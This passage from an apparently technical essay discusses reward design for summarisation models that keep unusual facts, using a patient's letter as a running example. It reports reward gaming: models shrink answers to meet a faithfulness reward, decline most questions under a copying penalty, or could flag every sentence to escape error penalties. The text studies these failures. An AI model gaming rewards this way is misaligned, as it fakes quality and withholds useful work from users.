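*Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* applies preference training to summaries, using several automatic measures of accuracy instead of human raters. The two summaries in each pair have similar wording, so the model learns from differences in facts rather than style. This improved factual consistency in models from BART to DeepSeek-R1. But a pair that differs only in "on Mondays" and "daily" can't teach a model to include a detail that both summaries omit, such as the burning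 hands.

Training for another task can make a model less likely to keep unusual details. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) builds pairs that teach a model to reach the correct answer even when the supplied context is misleading. That suits question answering, but a summary should report the dose that the patient says she takes, even if it seems wrong. To teach both behaviours, a developer could train the model on the same documents with both question-answering and summary requests, so that it has to learn from the request which behaviour is needed.

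The same work balances misleading contexts with correct and irrelevant ones. Training a model to summarize needs a similar balance of surprising and ordinary sources, or the model might learn to pick the stranger wording every time.

### Why a reward for supported claims can be met by saying less

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several outputs, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. An obvious score, or *reward*, for faithfulness is the share of the output's sentences that the source supports. But a very short summary can get a perfect score, as it can on the benchmarks.

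Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, used this reward to train Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, to answer questions from supplied passages. They then tried adding a penalty for moving away from the original model, or one for copying:

| Training | Supported sentences | Words per answer | Text copied | Questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 74 | 39% | 6% |
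| Reward for supported sentences | 99% | 14 | 73% | 0% |
| Same reward, penalty for moving away | 92% | 60 | 39% | 15% |
| Same reward, penalty for copying | 92% | 37 | 12% | 65% |

With the plain reward, nearly every sentence had support, but the answers shrank by four-fifths. They also contained fewer of the expected short answers (27.6%, down from 45.5%). Each penalty limited copying but made the model decline more questions. A summarizer trained this way would have little room to mention an odd symptom, though the study doesn't measure which facts disappeared.

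Pham and colleagues train models by scoring each sentence separately. A sentence gets credit only if the passages support it, the question alone doesn't, and less than half of it is copied in runs of five or more words. Training then compares each sentence with all the others the model wrote for that question. Across four models, the typical error rate in sentences that weren't copied fell by 38%, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%. However, the trained models were less likely to decline questions that the passages don't answer.

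The rule against copying could also discourage models from keeping unusual wording. The sentence "She reports that 'cold water burns my hands'" would get no reward, because five of its eight words are copied in sequence from the patient's letter, while "Cold water burns her hands" would be rewarded. A model could still keep a single dialect word such as "nesh" without losing the reward. Pham and colleagues say that an ordinary faithfulness reward already suits uses where people want exact quotation.

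Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, faced the same problem with long answers to factual questions. Their reward adds a term for detail and one for relevance:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu B.$$

$T$ is the number of claims, $F$ is the number that a web search supports, and $B$ is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than the original model's. Because of the logarithm, each extra supported fact adds less, from $0.41\lambda$ for the second to $0.05\lambda$ for the twenty-first. The relevance term is included because an early version, when asked about a lawyer called Leon Wildes, named his profession and then listed facts about immigration law.

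With this reward, hallucination rates fell by 23 percentage points on average and the answers contained 23% more supported facts. But the reward counts every fact equally, so a summarizer could still score well on the detail term by including only ordinary facts.

### Rewards for coverage

A developer could instead reward a model for how much of the source its summary covers. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) compares rewards for covering the source's topics (coverage, $C$), for staying on those topics (precision, $P$), and for both. Training on either reward alone improved that measure but worsened the other. Rewarding their harmonic mean, $2PC/(P+C)$, gave the best results. A summary with perfect precision and 10% coverage scores only 0.18 on this combined reward.

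Rewarding models for being informative, without enough checks, can also encourage them to guess. *MaxIM* (2026) trains models to update a summary as a text grows, rewarding both informativeness and consistency. Without the consistency reward, the contradiction rate on a set of chatbot conversations rose from 4.3% to 6.5%.

*SUMONE* (2026) uses a reward that may be better suited to keeping unusual details. It hides blocks of an AI agent's history and scores how well they can be reconstructed using the summary. A length penalty stops the summary from repeating everything.

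Under this reward, a summary gains little by stating what a reader could guess. Suppose that, without a summary, a model would correctly guess an arthritis patient's joint pain 80% of the time but their burning hands only 0.1% of the time. Mentioning the joint pain could raise the chance of a correct guess by at most 20 percentage points, while mentioning the burning hands could raise it by nearly 100. This is close to Peyrard's idea that a summary should favour what the reader doesn't expect. However, the reward still needs some measure of importance, because details such as phone numbers are hard to guess but may not matter.

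Rewards based on a specific prediction can have the opposite effect. *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains models to summarize information about an online service's users. When the reward was the probability of correctly predicting a user's action, the summaries focused on past activities and left out subtler information. For the same reason, a model trained to summarize the patient's letter with a reward for predicting whether she would attend her next appointment might not mention her burning hands.

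*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* suggests using its scoring model as a reward when training models to summarize public opinion. The scoring model rates how well a summary represents each person's opinion, so a developer could base the reward on the lowest scores instead of the average. But the scores correlate only moderately with people's ratings, and training could produce summaries that score well because of the scoring model's errors.

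### AdvSumm: training against the hardest version of a source

Gupta and colleagues tried to stop models from replacing the nationality stated in a biography with one that matches the person's name. Their method, AdvSumm, doesn't use examples of unusual nationalities. It distorts the model's internal representation of each source during training, in the direction that most increases its error:

$$e' = e + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial e}\right).$$

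Here $e$ is the list of numbers that represents the source, $L$ is the error against the correct summary, and $\epsilon$ sets the strength of the distortion. The model then learns to produce the same correct summary from the distorted version, $e'$. This is meant to make it rely less on fragile associations, such as between a name and a country.

For comparison, the researchers also trained BART on extra sources that they had paraphrased by translating them into German and back:

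| Model | Wrong nationality, all names | Wrong nationality, Asian names | Word overlap with human summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 5.6% | 13.4% | 43.5 |
| BART with paraphrased sources | 4.0% | 8.7% | 41.9 |
| BART with AdvSumm | 1.8% | 4.4% | 40.0 |
| Flan-T5 | 0.8% | 2.4% | 40.0 |
| Flan-T5 with AdvSumm | 0.7% | 2.3% | 37.9 |

AdvSumm removed about two-thirds of BART's errors but made almost no difference to Flan-T5, which had few errors to begin with. It also made both models' summaries overlap less with human-written ones. The test counts a summary as correct if it leaves out the nationality, so part of BART's improvement could come from omitting nationalities.

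AdvSumm also reduced emotionally charged wording when Gupta and colleagues applied it to political news. One measure of such wording fell from 3.26 to 0.84 for Flan-T5. They wanted neutral summaries, but the same effect would be unwelcome in a personal letter, since a patient who is frightened or angry may want her doctor to know it. The method needs a model with a separate component for reading the source. Many recent summarizers lack one, and the researchers leave adapting AdvSumm to them for future work.

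### Teaching rare words, personal style and restraint

When the vulnerable words are known in advance, developers can train on them directly. Yamashita, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Generative Error Correction for Rare Words*, did this for a model that corrects speech transcripts:

1. A language model writes four sentences containing each word on a list of rare words.
2. Speech software reads each sentence aloud in seven voices.
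3. A speech recognizer transcribes the recordings, often wrongly.
4. The correcting model learns to turn the faulty transcripts into the original sentences.

The researchers also gave the corrector a simple guide to the sounds, such as "thuh sun iz rahy-zing". Without it, a corrector may choose words that make sense but that nobody said.

On Japanese medical reports, the trained corrector raised the share of spoken rare words that came out correctly from 27.6% to 87.4%. Prompting the corrector without training it raised that share only to 29.8%. With the trained corrector, precision, the share of rare words in the output that were correct, fell from 99.1% to 97.0%. For every 1,000 rare words spoken, the output had about 600 more correct rare words and 25 more false ones.

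Training can also make a model find rare words where there are none. When the researchers used the International Phonetic Alphabet as the guide, the corrector found more of the rare words, but the character error rate on one set of Japanese talks rose from 15.5% to 27.3%. The medical recordings were synthetic, and the lists contained the words that the test measured. The method could help with words that someone puts on the list, such as a clinic's drug names or "nesh", but not with words nobody anticipated.

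Training a model on a user's own writing could teach it more of that person's vocabulary. If training on the patient's earlier letters raised the model's probability for "nesh" from 0.0001 to 0.01, the word's surprisal would fall from 9.2 to 4.6 nats. But the model could also learn misspellings such as "somthing", or copy an old dose into a new letter. Old letters also can't raise the probability of a new symptom.

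Another approach is to train editors to change less. Tests of minimal-edit grammar correction often use a score called $F_{0.5}$, which gives precision more weight than recall:

$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{0.25 \times \text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Here precision is the share of the model's edits that match an annotator's, and recall is the share of the annotator's edits that the model makes. Karpo and Chernodub's ban on paraphrase would have raised Qwen3-8B's score slightly, from 0.45 to 0.47, even though the model then corrected far fewer errors. A model trained to maximize this score would learn to leave doubtful wording alone, which should protect "nesh" but would also leave more misspellings uncorrected.

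### A proposed reward for unusual facts

None of these rewards directly measures whether a summary keeps unusual facts. The following one would, but it is only a proposal and nobody has tested it:

$$R = S + C + \lambda U.$$

$S$ is the share of the summary's claims that the source supports. $C$ is the share of the source's relevant facts that the summary keeps, weighted by importance. $U$ is the same weighted share for unusual facts only, and $\lambda$ sets how much extra credit the summary gets for keeping them. A word limit stops the model from including everything.

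Suppose a doctor gives the patient's methotrexate dose and her burning hands an importance of 3 each. Her stable joints, good sleep, lifelong sensitivity to cold and wish to scrap video appointments get 1 each, for a total of 10. The burning hands and the wish to scrap the appointments are the unusual facts. Here are two candidate summaries:

> A: Her joints are stable and she is sleeping well. She takes methotrexate 15 mg on Mondays.

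> B: Her joints are stable. She takes methotrexate 15 mg on Mondays. Cold things have burned her hands since she ate fish at a restaurant.

Everything in A has support. B makes four claims, and one of them is unsupported, because the letter doesn't mention a restaurant.

| Summary | $S$ | $C$ | $U$ | Reward if $\lambda$ = 0 | Reward if $\lambda$ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
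| B | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 1.45 | 1.60 |

A reward for supported claims alone would favour A, and $S + C$ would narrowly favour it too. Adding the extra term puts B ahead. Most of the change comes from the importance weights, since $\lambda$ only has to exceed about 0.07 for B to score higher. If $\lambda$ were above 0.8, the reward would wrongly favour a version of B that replaced the methotrexate dose with her view of video appointments.

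Developers could set $\lambda$ using the matched letters proposed earlier for measuring selective loss. They would increase it from zero until models lost equally important unusual and ordinary details at the same rate. Increasing it further would make the models lose too many ordinary details.

The reward would depend on a good list of facts for each source. Experts would have to supply or check the importance ratings, because a symptom and a trivial oddity can have the same surprisal. Just asking a language model to reward originality would be risky. Nik Khah and Bahreini found that when one trained judge was asked which story was more creative, it chose a scrambled version over the original 87% of the time.

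### When a model should not simply keep the detail

A model that kept everything unusual would also keep typos, false claims and private information. Unusual details are especially likely to identify someone. If 1 patient in 1,000 has a symptom, mentioning it narrows a group of 10,000 patients to about 10. Adding an unrelated detail shared by 1 patient in 100 would probably identify the patient. The patient's doctor needs to know about the symptom, but a summary for the clinic's appointments team should leave it out.

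For a possible mistake, the model can change the text silently, keep it as written, or keep it and flag it. The earlier example of methotrexate letters shows what is at stake. Of a million patients, 1,000 really take the drug daily and 1,998 write "daily" by mistake:

| What the model does | Real overdoses hidden | Mistakes left in | Letters to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silently changes "daily" to "weekly" | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
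| Keeps "daily" | 0 | 1,998 | 0 |
| Keeps "daily" and asks the patient | 0 | 0 | 2,998 |

This assumes that every patient answers the question correctly. Compared with keeping the word, asking takes about 1.5 checks for each mistake it corrects. If only 1 patient in 10,000 made the mistake, asking would take about 11 checks for each correction. The checks might still be worthwhile, because they would also draw attention to the real overdoses.

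Flags are most useful when a correction would change the meaning and an error could do harm. Too many flags are tiresome, and people may stop reading them. A model should be able to correct the patient's "somthing" without asking, because the meaning is clear, and leave "nesh" alone, because it isn't a mistake. If the writer isn't available, as with a summary for a doctor's files, the model can attribute the claim and address the flag to the reader: "The patient writes that she takes methotrexate daily; please check, as the usual schedule is weekly."

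Developers could train this behaviour with preference pairs in which the preferred response flags a doubtful dose but silently corrects an obvious misspelling. The reward would also need a small penalty for each flag, or a model could avoid being penalised for errors by flagging every sentence.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models similarly says that Claude should point out other bugs it notices while fixing a user's code, but not necessarily fix them. In the case of the letter, the same approach would mean asking about "daily" and letting the patient answer.
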